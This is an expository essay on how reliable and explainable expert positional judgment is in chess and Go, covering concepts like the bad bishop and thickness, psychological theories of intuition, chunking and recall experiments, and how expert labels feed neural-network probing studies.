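# How reliable and how explainable is expert positional judgment in chess and Go?

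## What positional judgment is, and what it means to check it

Positional judgment is the skill of assessing a chess or Go position from its lasting features, such as the pawn structure or the safety of a group of stones. It differs from calculation, in which a player works through a forced sequence of moves and looks at the result. A chess master who glances at a game and says that Black is worse because of a poor bishop has made two positional judgments. Players depend on such judgments because they usually can't calculate anywhere near the end of the game. Strong players make them within seconds and often can't state the rule they followed. Psychologists have studied the skill for that reason, and more recently researchers have relied on it when looking for players' concepts inside game-playing neural networks. Experiments can test how good these judgments are, but researchers must first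 define a good judgment.

### Positions, evaluations and ratings

In chess, two players each start with 16 pieces on a board of 64 squares and take turns moving. Under the *Laws of Chess* of FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, a player wins by checkmate, an attack on the opposing king that no legal move can answer. Many games end in a draw, for example when neither side could ever give checkmate with the pieces that remain. In Go, the players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones don't move, but a player can capture a stone, along with any connected stones of the same colour, by occupying every empty point next to them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. In either game, a position is the arrangement on the board, whose turn it is, and any facts about earlier moves that still affect which moves are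 legal.

An evaluation is a statement of which side stands better and by how much. Chess players have a standard seven-step scale, running from a decisive advantage for White through equality to a decisive advantage for Black. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) had players rate positions on this scale in *Intuition in chess*. An engine, which is a program that plays the game, gives its evaluation as a number. In chess the traditional unit is the pawn, so 1.0 meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. The developers of Stockfish, a very strong free engine, have since tied the number to results, so 1.0 now corresponds to a 50% chance of winning and 0.0 to equal chances, with a draw almost certain. An engine evaluation is therefore an estimate on a scale that the developers chose and have already changed once.

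An Elo rating measures playing strength and rises or falls with a player's results. The expected score in a game depends only on the gap between the two players' ratings. Under the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), a player rated 200 points above the opponent should score about 0.76 per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5. After the game, each rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a factor that is 10 for established players who have reached 2400. If an established player rated 2400 beats one rated 2600, the winner scores 1 against an expected 0.24 and gains 7.6 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. A rating of about 2000 marks an expert. When Chassy and colleagues collected their data, only 39 people in the world were rated 2700 or higher.

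Go players use grades as well as ratings. Learners count down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then up through the dan grades from 1 dan, and a difference of one grade is worth roughly one free move at the start of a game. The European Go Federation (EGF) maps the grades onto a scale derived from Elo's, with an average 1 dan at about 2100 and 100 points between grades, so that 6 dan is 2600. Professionals have separate dan grades, which the federation provisionally places between 2700 and 2940. These numbers can't be compared with chess ratings, because players in each game earn their ratings only against each other.

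Researchers reasonably use ratings to decide who counts as an expert, but ratings are based on wins and losses and don't measure positional judgment. A highly rated player probably has good positional judgment, but may owe many rating points to fast calculation or well-memorised openings.

### Two concepts outside the rules

A bishop moves diagonally, so it stays on squares of one colour for the whole game, and it cannot jump over other pieces. Pawns only move forward, and they often block one another for a long time. Players call a bishop bad when its own side's pawns stand on squares of its colour. Možina, Guid and colleagues tried to turn this concept into rules in *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning* (2008), which quotes a traditional definition from the chess author John Watson. By that definition, such a bishop is bad because the pawns restrict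 its movement and because it does not defend the squares in front of them. Watson adds that pawns in the centre matter most. The standard example is the French Defence, an opening in which Black places pawns on two light squares near the middle of the board, and the light-squared bishop starts the game behind them.

FIDE's basic rules specify how a bishop moves, what it may capture and how a game ends. They include no positional concepts, and an arbiter can enforce them without needing the idea of a bad bishop.

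Thickness in Go is even further from the rules, which determine captures and the final count but award no points for thickness. The word refers to strong, solid stones, typically a wall facing the open part of the board. According to *Atsumi*, an entry on the teaching site Go Magic, such a wall does not secure points directly. It becomes useful later, when its owner attacks weak enemy stones nearby or supports friendly ones.

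Go players use the word "thickness" in more than one sense. John Fairbairn (2011), in *What is thickness?*, a post on a Go forum, attributes much of the confusion to translation. English writers have used "thickness" for two Japanese nouns. *Atsumi* is the outward-facing wall that a player gets from a standard corner sequence, which Fairbairn calls "wannabe thickness", and *atsusa* is a solid position that nobody can sensibly attack. The related adjective can also describe the player whose more solid position promises a win in a close endgame, or a player's whole style. Fairbairn does not consider a wall thick if the opponent can attack it, however much influence it has. It needs a base or the makings of eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group from capture. Players also tend not to call a safe wall thick if too many stones are crammed into it, because "thick" usually implies "good".

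Another contributor to the same discussion replies that players usually do call outside influence thick, even when it has defects, and that usage varies between writers. These are forum posts, not a survey of usage, but a third contributor cites a small Japanese dictionary of Go terms that also lists three separate senses, so the variation seems to be more than one person's theory.

### Correctness of a judgment, application of a word

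One can put two quite different questions to an expert about the same position. The first is who stands better.

Each legal move from a position leads to a new position, and so on until every line of play ends in a win or a draw, since the rules prevent endless play. This branching structure is called the game tree. It gives every chess position an exact value, which one can in principle find by working backwards from the ends. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and drawn otherwise. The same procedure works in Go, with final scores at the ends of the lines.

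Every position has a value, but for most positions nobody can find it. In the more crowded positions that Chassy and colleagues used, the player to move had about 40 legal moves on average. With 40 choices per move, two moves by each side make about 2.5 million sequences, and a real game may have dozens of moves left. Exact solutions exist only for small or late positions. For other positions, researchers use an engine's evaluation instead, as Chassy and colleagues did when they scored their players' answers against the program Fritz 12. Because the game tree still determines the value, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) could list "an ultimately verifiable 'truth' in the position" among the attractions of chess for research.

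In chess, the exact value of a position in the game tree is a win, a loss or a draw, but the players' scale has seven steps. "White has a small advantage" therefore cannot be an exact value. It is probably closer to a forecast that White will win more often than Black when people who make mistakes play on from here. Game results can test that forecast, but it concerns the players as well as the position, because some exact draws are hard for people to defend.

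The second question, whether this bishop is bad, differs from the first because it is about whether a word applies, and the answer depends partly on how players use that word. Even if a search of the whole tree showed that the position is a draw, that would not settle whether the bishop is bad. Chess players have a saying that bad bishops protect good pawns, and a side can have a thoroughly bad bishop and a winning attack elsewhere on the board.

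Expert usage only partly settles whether a bishop is "bad", because the word has a purpose and players can misapply it by their own standards. A master who calls a bishop bad after overlooking that the blocking pawn can advance next move has made a plain mistake, and will usually admit it when somebody points to the pawn. In borderline cases, though, players use the word differently. For example, a bishop outside its own pawn chain can move freely in front of the pawns, even though they stand on its colour. Players who go by colour will call it bad, those who go by mobility will not, and further analysis of the position cannot show which of them is using the word correctly.

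Sometimes a single judgment contains both questions. Fairbairn writes that judging whether a position is thick "can be an art rather than a science", and gives the example of a group with a few loose stones hanging off it. One player regards the loose stones as bait to give away, and so sees no weakness, while another wants to keep them all. The game tree determines whether the opponent gains anything by attacking those stones, but not how much weakness a wall can have and still be called "thick".

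### Agreement and truth

In measurement theory, reliability is how closely repeated judgments agree, whether they come from several experts or from one expert who sees the same position again weeks later. Validity is how closely the judgments match what they are meant to measure.

Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. Ten novices might look at a drawn chess endgame in which each side has a king, some pawns and one bishop, with the bishops on opposite colours and White two pawns ahead. Endings of this type are often drawn because the defender can block the pawns on squares that White's bishop can never reach. If all ten novices count the pawns and answer that White is winning, their reliability is perfect, but they are all wrong because they relied on the same rule of thumb. Masters know about this particular ending, but they also share books, teachers and model games, and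 a mistaken rule in those sources could lead them to make the same kind of unanimous error.

Disagreement, however, does prove something about the first question, because if one expert thinks White is winning and another thinks the position is a draw, at least one of them is wrong. We can tell this without knowing the position's exact value.

A high rate of agreement among experts is fairly good evidence that a term such as "bad bishop" is the right description, but noticeably weaker evidence that White is winning. If nearly all strong players call a certain bishop bad, it is hard to see what could show them to be mistaken, unless they have all overlooked something in the position. If they are evenly split, there may be no fact that either half has missed.

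Positional judgment also matters for studying neural networks with a tool called a probe. A network such as AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, turns each position into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and nobody can read a concept off those numbers directly. A researcher therefore collects many positions, records the network's internal activity on each one, and labels each with an answer such as "bad bishop" or "no bad bishop". The researcher then trains the probe, a simple model, to predict the label from the activity. If it succeeds on positions it wasn't trained on, the network contains information about the concept, though it may not use that information when it chooses a move. The researcher needs labels both to train the probe and to test it. McGrath and colleagues got theirs from chess engines, because programmers had already written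 simplified versions of many chess concepts into them. For a concept that no programmer has captured, the labels have to come from people who know the game.

Errors in the labels then pass into the conclusions. If the experts mislabel one bishop in five, a probe that tracked the concept perfectly would match the labels only about 80% of the time, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network represents the concept poorly. An error that all the labellers share is worse, because the score doesn't reveal it. If they all merely count the pawns on the bishop's colour, a probe could score close to 100% by picking up that count, and the researcher would report that the network has a master's concept of the bad bishop when it may encode only where the pawns are.

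## Theories of why experts judge well and explain poorly

A researcher who suspects that labellers just count the pawns could ask them how they decide. Their answers would help only if players know how they decide, and psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether they do. Depending on the theory, a master who calls a bishop bad has recognised a familiar pattern, responded to the whole position without breaking it into parts or following rules, looked ahead at possible moves, or applied a concept they can also explain.

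### Tacit knowledge and recognition

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" and called such knowledge tacit. In his example, people recognise a friend's face in a crowd but usually can't say how, because they rely on the features while attending to the face as a whole. *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, a book chapter, gives two more examples, a physician who senses at once that something is wrong with a patient and chess masters who credit their success to intuition.

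Polanyi thought it was possible to communicate tacit knowledge. He noted that a witness who can't describe a face can often assemble it from police pictures of noses and mouths. Similarly, a master who can't define a bad bishop well may still be able to pick out examples.

Polanyi's account includes little about how the mind does this. Herbert Simon, an American psychologist and Nobel laureate, proposed a mechanism. He worked largely on chess, which he thought could serve psychology as the fruit fly serves genetics (Simon, 1973). He defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Medical Xpress (2013) gives the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. Dark clouds are a cue that brings back what the person knows about such clouds, and the person decides without feeling that they worked it out.

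Simon assumed that experts have the same mental limits as everyone else. In his theory, as described in Gobet and Chassy's *Expertise and Intuition* (2009), a master can attend to only one thing at a time and hold only a few items in short-term memory. The master's advantage is a large store of chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces, together with memories of what to do when one appears. For example, a player may have learned that a certain pawn structure in front of the enemy king is a reason to consider sacrificing a bishop, and the idea comes to mind when that structure appears. The player may once have worked this out slowly, but remembering the result doesn't repeat the work. Similarly, most adults know that seven eights are 56 without adding anything up, and could not find the steps of the addition by examining their own thoughts.

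The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart objected that any real position contains several chunks, each of which may suggest a different move, and that Simon had not explained how the player picks one. Gobet and Jansen later wrote a program, CHUMP, that made this choice using associations between patterns and moves learned from master games. In a new position, it chose a move based on how many patterns were associated with it and how often it had accompanied each pattern in training. CHUMP played weakly because it never looked ahead, but it did better in positions that called for positional judgment than in tactical ones. This is some evidence that recognition alone works better for positional judgment than for the rest of chess, but it comes from one weak program that chose moves and did not evaluate positions.

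If a person formed judgments the way CHUMP made its choices, they would have a preference but no argument for it. The only true explanation would be a tally of past cases, which people can't inspect.

### Chunks and templates

The original chunks held at most five or six pieces. That seemed too few to explain how a master grasps a whole position, so Gobet and Simon proposed that some chunks that players see often grow into templates. A template has a fixed core and slots for details that vary. The core might be the pawns and pieces that nearly always stand together in a certain opening, and one slot might record where a particular knight has gone. In the theory, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, while filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second. A template could in principle cover all 32 pieces, but those that researchers have identified usually hold 10 to 15.

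A program called CHREST implements parts of the theory. Its simulated eye takes in at most 25 squares at a time, and the program puts what it sees through a series of tests until it reaches a stored chunk. Its visual short-term memory holds three chunks. When a fourth arrives, the program drops the oldest, but it keeps the largest until it finds a larger one. The largest chunk also guides where the eye looks next, because it suggests where another familiar piece may stand. In this way the program assembles a view of the whole position from local information. A player whose mind worked like this would feel that they had seen the whole position at once, because the assembly takes only seconds and happens outside awareness.

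Gobet and Chassy, in *Towards an alternative to Benner’s theory of expert intuition in nursing* (2008), list five features of expert intuition:

- rapid perception of the situation
- lack of awareness of how the decision came about
- accompanying emotions
- a grasp of the situation as a whole
- decisions that are right more often than not

The last feature comes from Adriaan de Groot, the Dutch psychologist who began the study of chess thinking in the 1940s. He made it part of the definition, so a novice's hunches don't count as intuitions. Nor can anyone cite the definition as evidence that masters' quick judgments are good, because a judgment must already be good to count as an intuition.

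The theory explains the lack of awareness by proposing that the process that finds a chunk in memory is unconscious, so the player is aware only of what it delivers to short-term memory. A master may therefore notice that the dark squares look weak without knowing which pieces prompted the thought. Gobet and Chassy add that the learned link between a pattern and an action is a kind of small rule, but it differs from the rule the player once used consciously because experience has filled it with concrete detail. This suggests how a master's definition could go wrong. Someone who learned John Watson's definition of the bad bishop as a child and has since seen thousands of such bishops may judge by the detailed patterns but repeat Watson's definition when asked.

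CHREST and CHUMP show how recognition could be fast and unconscious, but template theory doesn't explain how a player gets from the layout of the pieces to a label such as "bad bishop". CHREST's chunks are lists of pieces on particular squares, but strategic concepts don't depend on particular squares. In the French Defence, Black's bad bishop starts on c8 behind pawns on e6 and d5. White can have an equally bad bishop on f1 behind pawns on d3 and e4. Players use the same term for both, though no piece stands on the same square in the two cases. Template slots can absorb small variations, but something more abstract must group these two bishops together. Gobet and Chassy think that experts have chunks containing positional concepts, linked to plans, but they acknowledge that CHUMP learned no such chunks.

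### Expertise without rules

The Dreyfus brothers denied that an expert judges a situation from its parts at all. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages of learning a skill. A novice follows rules that ignore the situation, such as "don't give up a rook for a bishop". An advanced beginner starts to use features that depend on context. A competent performer makes plans consciously, step by step. A proficient performer sees at once what matters but still has to think about what to do. An expert also knows what to do without deliberating. In routine situations, the brothers wrote, "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions; they do what normally works".

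The Dreyfuses make a stronger claim about explanation than Simon does. Simon held that a master's judgment depends on identifiable patterns the master can't report, whereas the Dreyfuses held that the master has stored the position as "an unanalyzable whole", so there is no hidden rule to report. In their view, a master who offers a rule is describing how a less advanced player would proceed. They accepted that experts deliberate when there is time and the outcome matters, but said that experts do so by reflecting on their intuitions rather than by calculating.

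The Dreyfuses supported this with an informal experiment in which an international master "more than held his own" against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers read aloud to him. Gobet and Chassy object that the Dreyfuses don't report how much weaker the opponent was, or how well the master played without the adding task. They also cite a controlled study by Robbins and colleagues (1995), in which a demanding second task made players' moves substantially worse. That study used tactical positions, so the Dreyfuses could reply that their master had won by positional play. Gobet and Chassy find this unlikely because almost every master game has moments when calculation is crucial. They are probably right about whole games. The experiment might still show that some positional judgments survive when a player has little attention to spare, but such judgments could still depend on parts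 of the position.

Hubert Dreyfus also argued that programs that search through moves without holistic understanding could not reach expert level at chess. Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion Garry Kasparov refuted that claim, though it doesn't show how people play.

Patricia Benner applied the theory's five stages to nursing and gathered much of her evidence by interviewing nurses in small groups. Gobet and Chassy point out that interviews are a poor way to study expert knowledge if it really is impossible to put into words. Asking an expert player to write a definition of thickness or the bad bishop would be a poor method for the same reason.

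### The number of pieces

The template and Dreyfus accounts both hold that experts see positions as wholes, so evidence that they do can't decide between them. Chassy and colleagues identified a prediction that might distinguish the two. On the template account, a player builds the whole from chunks, and finding each chunk takes time, so players who have only five seconds should judge positions with many pieces less accurately than positions with few. If experts instead take in the whole without identifying its components, Chassy and colleagues reason, the number of pieces should make no difference. Their players judged positions with more pieces less accurately, as the template account predicts.

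This result counts against the claim that experts grasp any position instantly, however crowded, but it is weaker evidence that they use chunks. A defender of the Dreyfuses could say that experts respond to a position based on its resemblance to whole positions they have seen before. Crowded positions can vary in far more ways than sparse ones, so experts will have seen fewer close matches and should do worse on them, even if they don't break positions into parts. Crowded positions may also be harder to evaluate by any method.

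Template theory implies, more specifically, that difficulty should depend less on the number of pieces than on the number of familiar groups the player has to find. A position with 25 pieces that form two well-known templates should be easier than one with 16 pieces scattered in unfamiliar places. Testing this would separate the accounts better, but it would be difficult. Familiar groups also make the whole position resemble others, so an experimenter would have to vary the number of groups while keeping overall familiarity about equal.

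### Search and reasons

Dennis Holding thought this discussion overstated the role of recognition. In *The Psychology of Chess Skill* (1985) he argued that skill lies mainly in searching ahead and evaluating the positions that result. He criticised Simon's chunks as too small to carry conceptual knowledge and too slow to form, problems that templates later addressed. He also objected that recognition applies only to the position on the board and has no connection with looking ahead. Gobet and Chassy consider this objection much weaker, because Simon and his colleague William Chase had already said that a player recognises new patterns in each position imagined during a search.

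On Holding's account, players should be able to explain much of their judgment, because they consciously work through a line move by move and can repeat it. A player might say, "Black is worse because the queens come off and then White's king reaches the pawn first." But the line has to stop somewhere, and unless it stops at checkmate or in an ending whose result is known, the player must make another positional judgment, about the final position. The line doesn't explain how the player makes that judgment.

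Fast games provide some evidence on how much search matters. Gobet and Chassy cite a study by Burns (2004) of speed chess, in which players average about five seconds per move. Speed chess results had a correlation of 0.9 with ratings from normal games, where players have about three minutes per move, so the two shared 81% of their variance. The best players in normal games are therefore mostly the best in speed chess too. Search could still matter a lot, because everyone could play much worse at speed and still finish in the same order. Players also search during fast games. Chassy and colleagues cite Chang and Lane (2016), who found that stronger players search more than weaker ones even with five minutes for the whole game, and sometimes spend over a minute and a half on one move.

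Barbara Montero and C. D. A. Evans (2011) rejected the Dreyfus account on different grounds, arguing that even the intuitive side of expert chess is rational. Gobet's *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2012) explains that "rational" here means that players can justify their actions. On this view, a strong player who calls a bishop bad is applying a concept and can give reasons, for instance that its own pawns block it. Montero's *Chess and the conscious mind* (2018) went further and argued that players deliberate consciously even in games with one minute per player. She drew on two small studies, players' own reports and theoretical considerations. Gobet thinks both sides are too extreme, and that expertise combines intuition with deliberate search.

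### Reasons afterwards, and judgments without steps

An expert's stated reason for a judgment may be a good one without being what produced the judgment. Suppose a master glances at a position, says that Black is worse, and, when asked why, says that Black's bishop is bad. The bishop may be bad, but the master may have reacted to Black's exposed king and then named the bishop because it was the easiest thing to put into words.

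An experimenter could test whether the bad bishop caused masters to judge Black's position as worse by moving the pawns so that the bishop becomes active, changing as little else as possible, and showing the new position to comparable masters. If they still think Black is just as much worse, the bishop probably didn't cause the original judgment. Montero and Evans's claim, as Gobet describes it, concerns justification, so it could be correct even if Simon was right about where the judgment comes from. Reasons are useful even if they didn't produce the judgment, because a player who can say why a bishop is bad can also check whether the reason holds and withdraw the judgment if it doesn't.

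The speed of a judgment also doesn't show that it was made without concepts. People read the word "bishop" in well under a second without noticing any steps, but they couldn't do it if they had never learned the letters. Similarly, a player who spent years consciously sorting pawns by the colour of their squares may now see at once which pawns are on which colour. Medical Xpress makes the general point that fast intuitive decisions often result from earlier explicit thinking.

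A player who judges a position in five seconds cannot be working through a spoken checklist. Chess manuals recommend comparing king safety, material, piece activity, pawn structure and several other criteria, but Chassy and colleagues calculate that just counting the pieces in a typical middlegame, at normal speaking speed, would take longer than five seconds. They also note that the manuals rarely explain how to combine the criteria. If White has more space but a weaker king, no formula determines who stands better, so even a player who can define every term must weigh the criteria in some unstated way. A player deciding whether a bishop is bad has to consider only a few things about that bishop and its own side's pawns, so explanations of strategic concepts may be more complete than explanations of who stands better.

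### Good detectors and good definers

The theories differ over whether an expert can recognise bad bishops, define them, or do both. If Polanyi or Simon is right, masters can be good at recognising bad bishops but poor at defining them. A researcher who needs labels should then collect them from masters and treat the masters' definitions as guesses, because a program written from a master's definition could easily label worse than the master does. Simon's account also implies that masters' labels should be less dependable on strange positions, such as those from games that a neural network plays against itself, because masters recognise what they have met before.

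Template theory gives more reason to expect that a definition can eventually be found. Under this theory, the whole consists of parts and relations between them, so a researcher could collect many labels, change one piece at a time, and work out which features the master responds to. If the Dreyfuses are right, any rule found this way will only approximate what the master does. Their account also implies that asking about a single bishop is unnatural, because it makes the expert pick out a component that expert judgment doesn't use. Labels for individual concepts might then be worse than the same person's verdicts on whole positions.

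If Holding is right, labellers should have time to analyse each position, because a label given in five seconds would leave out most of their skill. If Montero and Evans are right, strong players should be good at both labelling and defining, and when a master's definition conflicts with their labels, one or the other contains a mistake that the master could find by thinking again.

A researcher could test this by asking a master to write down a definition and label a few hundred positions, then having someone else use the definition to label the same positions. Close agreement would suggest that the master can define the concept as well as detect it. Poor agreement would be harder to interpret, because either the definition or the master's labels could be wrong. The researcher could then show the master both labels for each disputed position, without saying who gave which, and ask which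 is right. If the master mostly chooses the original labels, the definition has left something out.

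## Memory and perception experiments in chess and Go

Most of the evidence for the recognition account comes from experiments in which players look briefly at a position and then rebuild it from memory. The players don't have to say who stands better or whether a bishop is bad, so the results bear on positional judgment indirectly, by showing how much a player can take in during the few seconds a quick judgment takes.

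### Five seconds at the board

De Groot found no large differences between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, though masters were much better at finding good moves to consider. He did find a large difference in memory. He showed players a position from an unfamiliar recent grandmaster game for about five seconds and asked them to reproduce it. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of about 25 pieces on the right squares. Experts, the class just below master, placed about 72% correctly, and good club players about half.

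Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with three people: a master, a Class A player (a strong club player, one class below expert) and a beginner. Each sat at an empty board, with a second board beside it behind a partition. The experimenters removed the partition for five seconds and put it back, and the player then placed as many pieces as he could remember. The positions came from published games, some from the middlegame and some from the endgame. These are the average scores after the first look:

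| Player | Middlegames (24–26 pieces) | Endgames (12–15 pieces) | Puzzle positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 pieces | 8 pieces | 81% |
| Class A player | 8 pieces | 7 pieces | 49% |
| Beginner | 4 pieces | 4 pieces | 33% |

Chase and Simon added the puzzle positions because their master had done worse on the middlegames than de Groot's masters. Several of the middlegame positions were in the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of such positions. The new positions came from a book of puzzles based on master games, and none was in the middle of an exchange.

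Chase and Simon also took real positions and scattered the pieces at random over the board. All three players did worse on these than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage. His advantage on real positions therefore didn't come just from a better general memory. It didn't come from remembering particular games either, since he scored 83% on the four of the nine puzzle positions that he recognised within a second and 79% on the other five.

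A recall score reflects what the player inferred as well as what they saw. De Groot pointed out that someone could get more than 44% of the pieces right just by setting out a typical master position. Chase and Simon noticed that towards the end of a trial their players, especially the master, seemed to work out where pieces ought to be. A labeller who judges at a glance could make similar inferences and, on recognising a French Defence, might call Black's bishop bad because of a pawn on e6 that is no longer there.

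### Using pauses to find chunks

Chase and Simon used timing to identify the groups of pieces, or chunks, that masters were thought to remember. In a separate copying task, players could look back at the original position as often as they liked, and Chase and Simon assumed that a player picked up one chunk with each look. Pieces placed without looking back were seldom more than two seconds apart, while those separated by another look were about three seconds apart on average. Chase and Simon therefore treated pieces placed within two seconds of each other in the memory task as one chunk, and took a longer pause to mean that the player was recalling the next.

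A two-second pause is a meaningful boundary between chunks only if the pieces on either side of it are less closely connected than those within a chunk. To check this, Chase and Simon recorded whether each two successive pieces attacked each other, defended each other, stood on adjacent squares, had the same colour, or were of the same kind. They then calculated how often each combination of these relations would occur if the player picked pieces in random order. The observed frequencies had a correlation of 0.87 with the random ones for pieces separated by a long pause, but about zero (−0.03) for pieces placed in quick succession. The frequencies for quick successions in the memory task had a correlation of 0.89 with those for pieces placed after a single look in the copying task, so dividing the pieces by pauses and by looks produced much the same kind of group.

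The master's first chunk in a middlegame averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. This fitted the theory that experts have larger chunks but an ordinary short-term memory. The theory also predicted that all three would recall about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled 7.7 per middlegame and the other two between five and six. Chase and Simon suggested that he might organise chunks into larger structures, or that some of the pieces he seemed to remember were good guesses.

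Chase and Simon also looked at what the master's chunks contained. Of 77 chunks in 14 positions, 60 belonged to three types: pawn chains, in which pawns defend one another along a diagonal; the king's shelter after castling; and clusters of pieces of one colour. A few chunks seemed to depend on something more abstract. Chase and Simon picked out the 18 strongest attacks in these positions, and the master recalled at least two of the attacking pieces together in 11 of them. The attackers usually had a target in common, often the enemy king, but the target itself rarely appeared in the same chunk.

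### Later corrections

Masters keep some of their advantage on random positions. Chase and Simon found none, but they had tested only one master on a handful of such positions, too few to detect a small difference. Sala and Gobet later pooled studies of experts' memory for random material from their own fields. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, the correlation between skill and recall was 0.42 for games, so skill accounted for about 18% of the variation. The usual explanation is that a random arrangement sometimes happens to contain a small familiar group, such as two linked pawns, and a stronger player is more likely to know it.

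This correction helps the recognition theorists more than it hurts them. If experts could only respond to a position as a whole, as the Dreyfus brothers thought, they should have no advantage on a random board, where the whole makes no sense. The evidence isn't decisive, though. Strong players might also do better on random boards without using stored groups, because they have had more practice looking at chess pieces.

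Later experimenters also revised their estimates of chunk size upward. When masters rebuilt positions on a computer screen, they placed up to 15 pieces without a long pause, and in most cases players recalled no more than three chunks. Earlier estimates may have been lower partly because a player using real pieces can hold only a few at once and has to reach for more, which could make a large chunk look like several small ones. In another experiment, a master trained himself to reproduce nine positions shown one after another, with as many as 160 pieces correct. Nobody could do that by holding a few groups of four pieces in short-term memory, and such results led researchers to propose the templates described in the previous section.

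Recall also depends on where on the board a group of pieces stands. Saariluoma divided positions into quarters and swapped two of them. Players remembered the unmoved quarters well but not the swapped ones, although the pieces within each swapped quarter kept their arrangement. This counts against the view that chunks are concepts, since a concept such as the bad bishop doesn't depend on particular squares. However, swapping quarters also breaks up connections across the board and can produce illegal positions, so location may not be the only cause of the poorer recall.

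Weak players show some of the same effects. In *Cognitive foundations of chess performance in novice players*, published in the *Journal of Sports Sciences*, Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues tested 51 university students with six to 24 months of basic training. Petrova (2026) describes the experiment in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, an article for the news site PsyPost. The students saw 40 positions for five seconds each, half from games between highly ranked players and half random. Eleven experienced coaches had checked that the random positions could not come from a real game. The students placed more pieces correctly on the real positions, and their accuracy on these explained 35% of the variation in their estimated playing strength. Once recall was accounted for, scores on a visual working memory test did not explain significantly more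 of the variation.

The study shows that the link between recall and skill begins within the first two years of training. Petrova takes the results to mean that novices rely more on recognising patterns than on calculating moves, but the experiment doesn't show this. The researchers measured planning and related abilities with general tests, such as moving discs between pegs and mentally rotating shapes, not by having the students calculate in chess positions. They also estimated playing strength from a test of ten chess puzzles.

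### Chunks in people who don't play

Chase and Simon treated the relations inside chunks as a sign of chess knowledge. A simple test is to give the same task to people who have no chess knowledge. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015) compared 25 rated players with 25 people who couldn't correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves.

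Gong and colleagues also identified chunks by a second method, which ignored timing. Participants saw each position for five seconds, rebuilt it, and then saw and rebuilt it again, up to five times. If someone placed the same pieces together on the first two attempts, in any order but with no other piece in between, those pieces counted as a chunk. Suppose a participant places a king, a rook and three pawns in succession, and next time places the same five in a different order. They count as one chunk of five, even if the participant hesitated for three seconds before the rook, which would have split the chunk under the pause method.

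In this study, the new method worked better than the pause-based one. Gong and colleagues used the chunks that people formed on one real position to predict how many pieces they would recall on another. The number and size of the pause-defined chunks explained 15% of the variation in recall. Adding the repeated-recall chunks raised this to 62%, and then removing the pause-defined ones left it at 61%. One weakness of the new method, which Gong and colleagues acknowledge, is that a participant may form a group during the first attempt and repeat it in the second. That group would count as a chunk even though the participant did not know it before the experiment.

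On real positions, the players recalled more chunks than the non-players (2.7 against 1.0 on average), and their largest chunk was bigger (4.6 pieces against 2.6). On random positions, the two groups did not differ significantly on either measure. Among the rated players, those with higher ratings tended to have a bigger largest chunk (correlation 0.60 after controlling for age).

Gong and colleagues found no significant difference between players and non-players in the relations within chunks when they counted all five of Chase and Simon's relations: attack, defence, closeness, shared colour and shared kind. Anyone can see that three white pawns in a row form a group. Similarly, in Chase and Simon's study, the pattern of relations in the beginner's copying had a correlation of 0.95 with the master's. The players differed from the non-players only when Gong and colleagues counted attack and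 defence alone. About 63% of the players' chunks contained such a relation, compared with 36% of the non-players' chunks.

A chunk in the recall task is therefore partly a product of ordinary vision. When a master recalls a cluster of pieces together, a researcher can't conclude that the cluster reflects chess understanding, because someone who has never played might have recalled it too. Non-players' recall provides a baseline to subtract. The comparison is less informative about masters, since none took part. The ratings ran from 411 to 2166, and each participant saw only two real positions and two random ones in the five-second condition that Gong and colleagues analysed.

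### Overlapping groups in Go

Judith Reitman applied the pause method to Go in *Skilled perception in Go* (1976), testing one master and one beginner. As in chess, skill improved memory for meaningful patterns much more than for random ones. Reitman also tried to divide the stones each player recalled or copied into chunks by the time between placements, but found no single pause length that gave consistent and accurate chunks for either player.

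The trouble seems to have been the structure of the groups. Burmeister, Saito and colleagues, in *Memory Performance of Master Go Players*, summarise Reitman as concluding that chunks in Go form overlapping clusters, rather than separate groups recalled one after another or small groups nested inside larger ones. The pause method fails when groups overlap. For example, a stone at the end of a wall may also help to confine an enemy group in the corner. After placing it, the player might continue along the wall or turn to the corner, and might not pause in either case. Timing alone would assign the stone to one group or merge the two. Repeated recall would do better if the player kept to the same groups, but could miss them if the player continued along the wall on one attempt and turned to the corner on the next.

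Memory tests by Burmeister and colleagues suggest another reason for overlap. Three very strong amateurs, one of 8 dan and two of 6 dan, watched the opening moves of professional games appear on a screen one stone at a time, then replayed them in order. The 8 dan's accuracy didn't drop much until the stones came every half second. He said afterwards that he had made up a "story" as the moves appeared, and one of the 6 dans said that he remembered what the players had been thinking. If so, a stone would be grouped in memory with the distant move it answered as well as with its neighbours. Three players' descriptions of their own memory are weak evidence, but one of the 8 dan's mistakes fits his account. A move surprised him during the presentation, and he later misplaced the move just before it but got the following ones right.

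In a second task, the 8 dan and one of the 6 dans saw only the first stone and had to guess the rest of the opening, learning after each guess whether it was right. The screen was slow to update, and the 8 dan sometimes guessed many moves in a row without waiting for it, almost always correctly. This result is the Go counterpart of de Groot's 44% in chess. A strong player can reconstruct much of a typical opening without having seen it, so a high score on an ordinary recall task does not come entirely from memory of what was shown.

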